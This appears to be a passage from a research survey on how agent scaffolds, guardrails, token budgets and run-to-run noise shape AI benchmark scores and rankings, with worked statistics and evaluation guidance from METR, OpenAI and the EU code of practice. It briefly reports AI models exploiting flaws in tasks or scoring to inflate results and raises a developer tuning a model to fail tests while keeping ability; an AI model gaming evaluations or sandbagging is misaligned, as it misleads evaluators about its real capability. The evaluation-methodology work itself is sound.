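Donahue's median of 15.6 points comes from leaderboards, and the choice of pairs makes it larger. For some benchmarks, Donahue paired each model's highest-scoring entry with its lowest, which tends to pick lucky runs for the high score and unlucky runs or faulty set-ups for the low one. In many other pairs, Donahue compared a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, and the specialized scaffold scored higher in 34 of 36 of these pairs. The median gap was 31 points on the small version of SWE-bench Verified but 8 on a web-browsing benchmark where, according to Donahue, the scaffolds have become more alike.

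These gaps are a reason for caution when comparing two published scores, but they are a poor estimate of how much scores would change if an evaluator switched between two competent general-purpose scaffolds, which is closer to what Liu and Han tested.

Leaderboard scores for the same model in different scaffolds can also support opposite conclusions about whether models do better in their developer's own scaffold. Donahue notes that on a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude models scored 18 to 36 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, than in another scaffold. He sees this as an advantage of developing the model and the scaffold together. But *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise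 scored 59.4% in Google's own scaffold and 80.2% in another company's.

The Meta-Harness method repeatedly rewrites a scaffold in response to test results. Zheng and colleagues followed its original procedure, which develops and evaluates the scaffold on the same tasks, and they warn that its gains can't be fairly compared with those of other scaffolds. A scaffold can fit a test too closely, just as a tuned prompt can.

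### Task type, time limits and memory

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. On Arjmandi's 61 tasks from existing software, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one. On the 19 contest problems, it scored 23.7 points higher. Weighted by the number of tasks, these combine to the overall difference:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2 pp

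Either scaffold could have scored higher with a different mix of tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 did not show the same pattern, so the reversal needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

How timed-out runs were graded could also have decided the result. In the neutral scaffold, 32 of Opus's 160 runs reached the 20-minute limit, compared with one run in Anthropic's scaffold. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 runs passed. If timeouts had counted as failures, as an early design document specified, Anthropic's scaffold would have led by about 6 points.

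METR checked for a similar problem with its token limit. Quadrupling the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, so a lack of tokens probably did not lower Claude Code's result.

A limit on the length of a single reply appears to explain much of Qwen3.8-27B's loss in OpenCode. Claude Code prompted the model to continue whenever a reply hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, an increase just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076).

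A scaffold's handling of long histories matters most when the model's input limit is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model's input to 20,480 tokens on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 43 tasks with a scaffold that supplied the full conversation, and 72 with a version that shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same changes also helped three other models.

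Memory management mattered less in the study by Liu and Han, where the models had their normal input limits. The mini-swe-agent scaffold does not shorten its history, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 runs on the hard tasks ended because the history exceeded the input limit. But the other two scaffolds failed most of those tasks too. A test with short tasks, or with a model that accepts long inputs, may therefore find no benefit from a feature that is essential under tighter limits.

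### Noise between identical runs

When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks switched between solved and unsolved. The median was also 13% when they changed the scaffold, but 26% when they changed the model.

With 45 tasks, 13% means that about six outcomes change. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs is

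√6 / 45 ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. A gap of up to 10 points between two scaffolds on a test this small is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Liu and Han calculate that their 45-task test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

Even on a larger test set, a single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three scaffolds in its first run on the larger set. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

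Small differences take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Comparing many scaffolds makes the problem worse, because the gap between the best and worst of seven is larger than the typical gap between two. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of at least 1.5 points between identical runs on 500 tasks. If the noise in Harness-Bench is similar, its 274 tasks would give a standard deviation of about 2 points, and seven equally good scaffolds would be expected to span

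2.7 × 2.0 ≈ 5.4 points

Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smallest gaps they report, around 5 points, could be due to chance. But the Nanobot scaffold came last for six of the ten models, which would rarely happen by chance. Qwen's 39-point gap is also far too large to be noise.

Liu and Han looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably beats another. For the two Qwen models, they examined the hard tasks on which two scaffolds had different outcomes in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold won both times on 5 of these tasks, and the winner changed on 7, as expected from chance. When they compared the two models in the same scaffold, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

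### Whether stronger models need less help

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo needed special commands to edit code reliably, whereas Opus 5.5 does as well with only a command line as it does in a full product. This suggests that models need scaffolds less as they improve. Starace preregistered and tested the prediction that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, excluding attempts spoiled by the software defect.

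| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 pp | 26 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 pp | 22 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 pp | 28 pp |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 pp | 17 pp |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 pp | 6 pp |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held for the easier questions and failed for the harder ones, where the strongest model had the largest gap. In a statistical test over all the questions, the scaffold's effect also varied between models, but not in the predicted direction.

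This refutation is weaker than it seems because Opus's 28 points depend on the loop with the different tools. Starace also switched off reasoning for all models to control costs. A scaffold that prompts the model to plan can replace some of the missing reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. One result from Liu and Han fits this explanation. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower in mini-swe-agent but 2 to 3 points higher in the two full products. However, 11 points is only five of the 45 tasks, so this is at most weak evidence.

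Donahue found that the gap between published scores grew by 0.24 points for each point on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability. This hardly supports the idea that strong models need less scaffolding, but the models and benchmarks in the collection vary too much to isolate the effect of ability. The strongest model in the analysis scored 46 on the index, yet Donahue extends the conclusion to models that scored around 60.

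In Harness-Bench, by contrast, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a very low score in one scaffold both lowers a model's average and increases its variation. The pattern is also weaker when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, but the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 9.1 points between scaffolds.

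A more direct test comes from Ramp, which ran models in their developers' own scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results for 13 models with their scores on Artificial Analysis' index. These are the three largest and three smallest losses, from the strongest model to the weakest:

| Model | Ability index | Change without own scaffold | Own scaffold | Command line only |
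|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | −0.4 pp | 73.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | +3.4 pp | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | −9.8 pp | 70.4% | 60.6% |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | −0.8 pp | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | −9.0 pp | 64.4% | 55.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | −9.8 pp | 52.4% | 42.6% |

The two strongest models in this table either lost almost nothing or gained. Across all 13 models, ability explained 30% of the variation in the score change (p = 0.051), so the trend is suggestive but uncertain. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9 points more. Each developer's models also started from its own scaffold, so the comparison mixes the strength of the model with the quality of the scaffold.

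Naresh Jain's experiment from October 2026 shows how a scaffold can help a weaker model without helping a stronger one. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a post by an AI agent called Foma, reports the results. Jain had two models build the same web service ten times with extra support and ten times without. The support was a set of formal specifications with worked examples, and a procedure for checking the work against them. A separate program ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents had not seen.

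| Model | Runs that passed every test, without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Sol used about 10.5 times as many tokens with the support, and its cost per attempt rose from $0.41 to $2.68. Luna with support cost about $0.27 per successful run, less than Sol without it. Luna's improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten runs per version.

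But the support gave Luna information as well as checks. Its failed runs passed 94.8% of the functional tests on average, and the errors were often details such as a wrong status code or the wrong name for a setting. The specifications described how the service should respond to failures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that information from the effect of the checking procedure. Sol had no room to improve on this task but might have benefited on a harder one. Jain also used a low reasoning setting and a single, unusually detailed task.

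How hard a task is for the model seems to explain these results better than the model's strength alone. Opus 4.7 had little to gain on GAIA's easier questions, where it already scored 83% in the ordinary loop, and much more to gain on the harder ones. Sol had nothing to gain on Jain's task. But even with room to improve, a model may not benefit from a scaffold. In Liu and Han's study, several models failed about half of the hard tasks in every scaffold. A scaffold helps only if it prevents or repairs the errors the model makes, such as a reply cut off halfway or a forgotten requirement.

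### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A scaffold can change every score without changing the order of the models. If model A leads model B by D₁ points in one scaffold, its lead in another is

D₂ = D₁ + (A's gain − B's gain)

If a scaffold adds 20 points to the scores of both model A and model B, A's lead stays the same. B overtakes A only if its gain exceeds A's by more than A's original lead. Rankings are therefore least likely to change when the models' scores are far apart and the scaffold affects them similarly.

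In the study by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first, GLM 5.1 second and Qwen 3.6-flash third in all seven scaffolds, even though Qwen's score ranged from 38.5% to 62.8%. Starace cites a larger analysis by Ndzomga (2026), which covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. In that analysis, changing scaffolds made a model's score harder to predict, but the order of the models remained stable.

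Even when models rank in the same order across scaffolds, comparing models run in different scaffolds can mislead. In Zheng and colleagues' results, GLM 5.1 scored 73.1% in its best scaffold, higher than DeepSeek's 71.5% in its worst.

Models of similar strength change rank more easily between scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 ranked third of ten models in OpenCode and ninth in Claude Code. GLM-5.3-Flash ranked first in Nanobot and eighth in Codex. Some of these changes must be noise, because only a few points separated most of the models and each combination of model and scaffold ran once. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

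The repeated runs by Liu and Han give better evidence. On the hard tasks, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 in its two runs with mini-swe-agent, compared with 21 and 20 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 27 in both runs, and HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. The order of these two models reversed in both rounds of runs. Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 tasks in every scaffold, well ahead of both.

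On GAIA, the ranking depends on both the scaffold and how failed attempts are counted. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.7 by about 69% to 56% in the ordinary loop. With the planner, actor and rater, Opus led by 84% to 75% if attempts spoiled by the software defect are excluded. If those attempts count as failures, Opus scores about 70% and Gemini keeps its lead.

Training may explain why some models respond differently to the same scaffold. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records of work in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Developers increasingly sell a model and a coding agent together, so a seemingly neutral scaffold may favour a model trained in a similar one.

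## Choosing how much scaffolding a test should have

Since no scaffold is neutral, an evaluator has to start from the question the test should answer. Three common questions need different set-ups.

| Question | Suitable set-up | Error to fear |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most a capable user could get from the model? | The best prompts, tools and scaffold such a user could build, with a generous budget | Too little support hides an ability |
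| What will ordinary users get? | The product they use, with its default settings and typical requests | Too much support credits the model with the evaluator's work |
| Which of two models is better? | The same tasks, help and budget for both | The help suits one model better and decides the ranking |

A ceiling test, which measures the most a model can do, should still include only help that a real user could supply. A skilled hacker could write a good scaffold but would not have Cybench's subtasks, because only someone who has already solved the challenge could write them. In a test for ordinary users, whether a guardrail belongs depends on what those users have. The tobacco-tax test should include the list of vetted datasets if the model will work at an institute that maintains such a list. For other users, the list makes the score too high.

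When a test compares two models, the amount of scaffolding matters even if both models get the same amount. If they get so much that both solve nearly every task, or so little that both fail, their scores will hardly differ even if one model is much better.

### Strong elicitation and controlled comparisons

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction for outside testers. For a claim about "capability under strong elicitation", the tester uses the strongest credible set-up, including the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably choose, and explains why it is credible. For a "controlled comparison", the tester fixes the tasks, scoring and budget, and runs all the models in the same scaffold or in a set of standard scaffolds chosen in advance. If each model gets its own optimized set-up, OpenAI wants testers to report the result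 as a comparison of systems.

OpenAI says a standard set-up can miss an ability because the scaffold lacks a useful feature or the token budget is too small. GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed the history as it grew, so a scaffold without this feature would have understated the model's ability. In a similar test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test is a lower bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI recommends reporting it as one.

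Strong elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This helps predict what users will get, since many of them use Codex. OpenAI also suggests the command-line version of Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different developers, which is harder to justify. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Codex as explicitly optimized for OpenAI's models. METR found no advantage for GPT-5 in Codex, but readers of a comparison run only in Codex could still suspect that it favoured OpenAI's models.

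### METR's guidelines and current practice

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for ceiling tests, mainly for testing a model's ability to act autonomously. The tests are meant to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, for three reasons: someone might steal the model and train it further, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the test but keeps most of the ability.

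The evaluator first trains the model in basic tool use and gives it the best available scaffold, then studies its failures on a development set of tasks. METR distinguished three kinds of failure. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, for example when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task but may hurt on another. For example, checking every step catches errors that an agent would otherwise miss, but the agent may run out of tokens.

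On the separate test set, the evaluator corrects every spurious failure by rerunning the task, repairing the run or counting it as a success. Real failures count as failures if the evaluator has made a good-faith attempt to fix such failures on the development set. The evaluator can either correct trade-offs like spurious failures or work on them in advance and accept those that remain.

Counting a refusal as a success makes sense in a ceiling test, because a little further training could remove the refusal. It would be a serious mistake in a test of what ordinary users get, because a user who is refused gets nothing. METR's guidelines also guard more against scores that are too low than against scores that are too high. Evaluators may exclude or repeat faulty runs, but if the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. To catch scores that are too high,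 evaluators should suspect overfitting if the development score is much higher than the test score, and should look for memorized solutions.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these three groups.

METR still uses much of this procedure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The scaffold options include a simple loop (ReAct), METR's more elaborate Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. The staff then run the model six times on each task of a larger test set, for about 1,000 runs. Software and human reviewers look for runs that exploited the scoring, and the staff check whether the model had enough tokens.

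This procedure is a compromise between a ceiling test and a controlled comparison. All models get the same tasks and scoring, but not necessarily the same scaffold. Preliminary measurements suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the choice of scaffold can matter. Better elicitation cannot make up for tasks that are too easy, and METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

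### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" when they test for severe risks. They can adapt the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing time, or train the model further.

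To answer the ceiling question, the elicitation has to be at least as good as what relevant misusers could manage. To answer the ordinary-user question, it has to match the model's expected use, for example by using the same scaffold and tools as a planned product. One test may not meet both requirements, because a criminal's custom scaffold can be very different from a consumer app.

Developers also promise to allow a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their evaluators need enough time, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. For most tests, 20 business days is given as an appropriate period. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must explain how the evaluators elicited the model and how scores compare between settings.

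The code lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. A scaffold that fits the new model poorly could give it too little support and make it look safer than it is. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors in this comparison.

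### One shared scaffold or the best for each model

Testing models in a shared scaffold removes one explanation for a difference between their scores, but such comparisons used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, selected nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold. They built common software for running the tests and used it for 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000.

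The main objection to a shared scaffold is that it may fit one model better than another. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Kapoor and colleagues tried two scaffolds. Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which controls the browser through automation software, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The best answer is to choose several shared scaffolds before seeing any results and publish the scores from all of them.

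The case for giving each model its best scaffold is that serious users will look for one, so they learn little from a score obtained with a poor scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with specialized ones written for two benchmarks. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research results (CORE-Bench Hard) and in 11 of 12 on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified Mini).

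The trouble with this approach is that the score also measures the engineers' effort. If they spend a month on model A's scaffold and a day on model B's, A may win because of the extra time. The highest of several scores is also partly due to luck, as is the score of the best of many tuned prompts. An evaluator can reduce both problems by giving each model the same development time and number of trials, choosing the scaffold on development tasks, and running only the best one on the test. But equal effort may not bring two models equally close to their best.

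A small set of shared scaffolds is the better default for ranking models, because it shows whether the order depends on the scaffold. In a ceiling test, sharing a scaffold has no advantage, and the evaluator should use the best one available. OpenAI would prefer a custom scaffold for every task and model but considers this impractical for now.

### A two-by-two test

Zhang and colleagues recommend that evaluators run at least two models in at least two scaffolds on the same tasks. The task order, grading program, model settings and stopping rules stay the same throughout. An invented example shows what this can reveal. Suppose that two models check 200 claims like the one about tobacco taxes, with and without the two guardrails (separate calls and the list of vetted datasets):

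| Model | With guardrails | Without guardrails | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | −30 pp |
| B | 78% | 70% | −8 pp |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(−8) − (−30) = 22 pp

Removing the guardrails lowers A's score by 22 points more than B's, so A goes from leading by 2 points to trailing by 20. The average drop of 19 points describes neither model well.

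The ranking that matters depends on how the model will be used. An institute that will supply the datasets and run the five steps itself can treat the models as about equal. Someone who will give the model a single instruction should choose B, but the guarded test alone would not have shown this.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version that tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, twice per combination. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the fullest one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13.0 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. All three models improved in both runs, so the fullest scaffold almost certainly helped.

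The evidence that the scaffold changes the ranking is much weaker. Each model came first in one of the three scaffolds, and the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the largest number possible with three models and three scaffolds, but three equally good models ranked at random in each scaffold would produce six reversals 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar strength, and three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one run out of 200.

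### Adding one guardrail at a time

The two-by-two test changes both guardrails at once. The scaffolds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment differ in even more ways, since the fullest one added retries, a condensed history, self-checks and several other features. The researchers suggest changing one layer at a time as the next step. The two intermediate versions of the tobacco-tax test, with one guardrail each, do this:

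| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 50% | 70% |
| Separate calls only | 54% | 71% |
| List of datasets only | 74% | 77% |
| Both guardrails | 80% | 78% |

The list alone adds 24 points to A's score, while the separate calls alone add only 4, which suggests that A is bad at finding suitable data. Together the guardrails add 30 points, so the calls help A slightly more once it has good data from the list, adding 6 points instead of 4.

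With more guardrails, the evaluator should also remove each one from the full version, because some may have the same effect. Suppose a hint that names a good data source raises A's score by 24 points, just as the list does, and the two together raise it by 25. Removing either one lowers the score by only one point, so both look useless. Adding each one to the bare version shows that A scores much higher with at least one of them.

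Testing the effect of adding or removing each of four guardrails takes ten versions of the test: one with no guardrails, one with all four, four with only one, and four with one missing. Testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16. A series of set-ups that each change several rules at once, like the levels of guidance in Curation-Bench, needs fewer versions but cannot show which rule changed the score.

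### Pairing by task and repeating runs

A's 2-point lead with the guardrails is four claims out of 200, which is far too few to rank the models. Even B's 8-point loss is uncertain if the evaluator treats the two versions as separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.044

and the 95% interval runs from −16.6 to +0.6 points, so the guardrails might make no difference to B.

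But B worked on the same 200 claims both times, and the evaluator can compare the outcomes claim by claim. Suppose B got 134 claims right in both versions, 22 only with the guardrails, 6 only without them and 38 in neither. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(22 + 6 − (22 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.026

The interval now runs from −13.1 to −2.9 points, which excludes zero. The scores haven't changed, but pairing has removed the uncertainty that comes from some claims being harder than others.

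With one run per version, the evaluator cannot tell which of those 28 changes the guardrails caused. If identical runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as they did on the hard tasks that Liu and Han reran, 26 of 200 outcomes would change even if the set-up stayed the same. The evidence for an effect is that 22 of the changes went one way and only 6 the other. Repeating the runs gives a success rate for each claim in each version, so the evaluator can see where the guardrails matter, but it cannot make up for a small number of claims.

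It also helps to alternate between versions of a test instead of finishing one before starting the next. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind the same name without notice. If that happens after one version is run and before the other, any resulting change in scores looks like an effect of the guardrails.

### How a budget can favour one scaffold

When two scaffolds are given the same budget, the result can depend on whether the limit is in tokens or in money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.6 used 60.4 million tokens in the minimal scaffold and 43.7 million in the one with a condensed history. But the minimal scaffold cost less, $24 against $30, possibly because it resends its history unchanged and providers often charge less for repeated text. A tight token limit would therefore favour the condensed history, while a tight spending limit would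 favour the minimal scaffold. With GPT-5.4, the minimal scaffold used more tokens and also cost more.

On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. In comparisons with the same model, Kapoor and colleagues' general-purpose scaffold was usually less accurate than the specialized ones but cost less in 20 of 24 cases.

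A cheap scaffold with a lower score can be the better choice if it allows more attempts. Suppose scaffold X costs $1 per attempt and solves 50% of tasks, and scaffold Y costs $3 and solves 75%. With $2 per task, Y may run out of money before it finishes. With $3, X gets three attempts, and if these succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Giving a model several attempts at each task helps only if someone can recognize the correct result, as in a hacking challenge where the flag either works or doesn't. It also doesn't help if the model always fails the same half of the tasks, because three attempts then solve no more than one.

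OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is $2 for X and $4 for Y. An attacker who can afford many attempts may be dangerous even with a low success rate. A graph of scores at several budgets is more informative than a single number because it shows the budget at which one scaffold overtakes another and whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

### What a report should disclose

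Most published tests leave out much of this information. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They could get machine-readable full text for 4,766 of these and checked whether each paper reported settings such as the prompting strategy, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. For 3,052 papers, they could determine which settings applied, and only 36 of those papers (1.2%) reported every applicable setting.

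About 72% of the papers described the prompting strategy. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. The share of papers with complete information rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. A language model extracted these details and will have made some mistakes, and many of the papers are medical studies, so the figures don't describe specialist agent benchmarks. But the omissions matter because about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general from one set-up.

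Gringras and Salahshoor also show how the effects of missing support could add up. In their illustration, nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning and tools, reduce a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9%. The total drop does not measure the effect of support, because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons and the three measured steps also changed the model.

Their remedy is a 13-item checklist. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for agents, which describes seven layers of the scaffold:

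- the computing environment and its limits
- the tools and their error messages
- how the scaffold shortens or retrieves history
- the loop, with its rules for retrying and stopping
- the logs
- the checks on the model's output
- the permissions

The card's minimum fields do not include hints, subtasks or answer options, which can help a model more than any tool, and they do not include the cost. OpenAI's list of what to report adds the claim under test, the number of attempts, the tokens and the cost. For the tobacco-tax test, a combined report could look like this:

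| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | What users with a single instruction and web access will get |
| Model | Exact version, provider, date and reasoning setting |
| Guardrails | None in the main test; separate calls and ten vetted datasets in the comparison |
| Scaffold and prompt | Published code, full prompts and tool list |
| Development | Hours spent on the scaffold, versions tried and tasks used to choose between them |
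| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and attempts, with the actual cost per claim and per success |
| Results | Scores with and without each guardrail, number of runs and intervals for the paired differences |
| Exclusions | Refusals, crashes and suspected cheating, with the score if they count as failures |

Even a complete description of the settings can miss a serious problem. Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold from the official code of TAU-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The scaffold's prompt included worked examples, some of which were actual test tasks. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, through an automated analysis of the logs, and discarded the results. Publishing the code had not been enough to expose the problem, so evaluators also need to read transcripts and publish them where they safely can.
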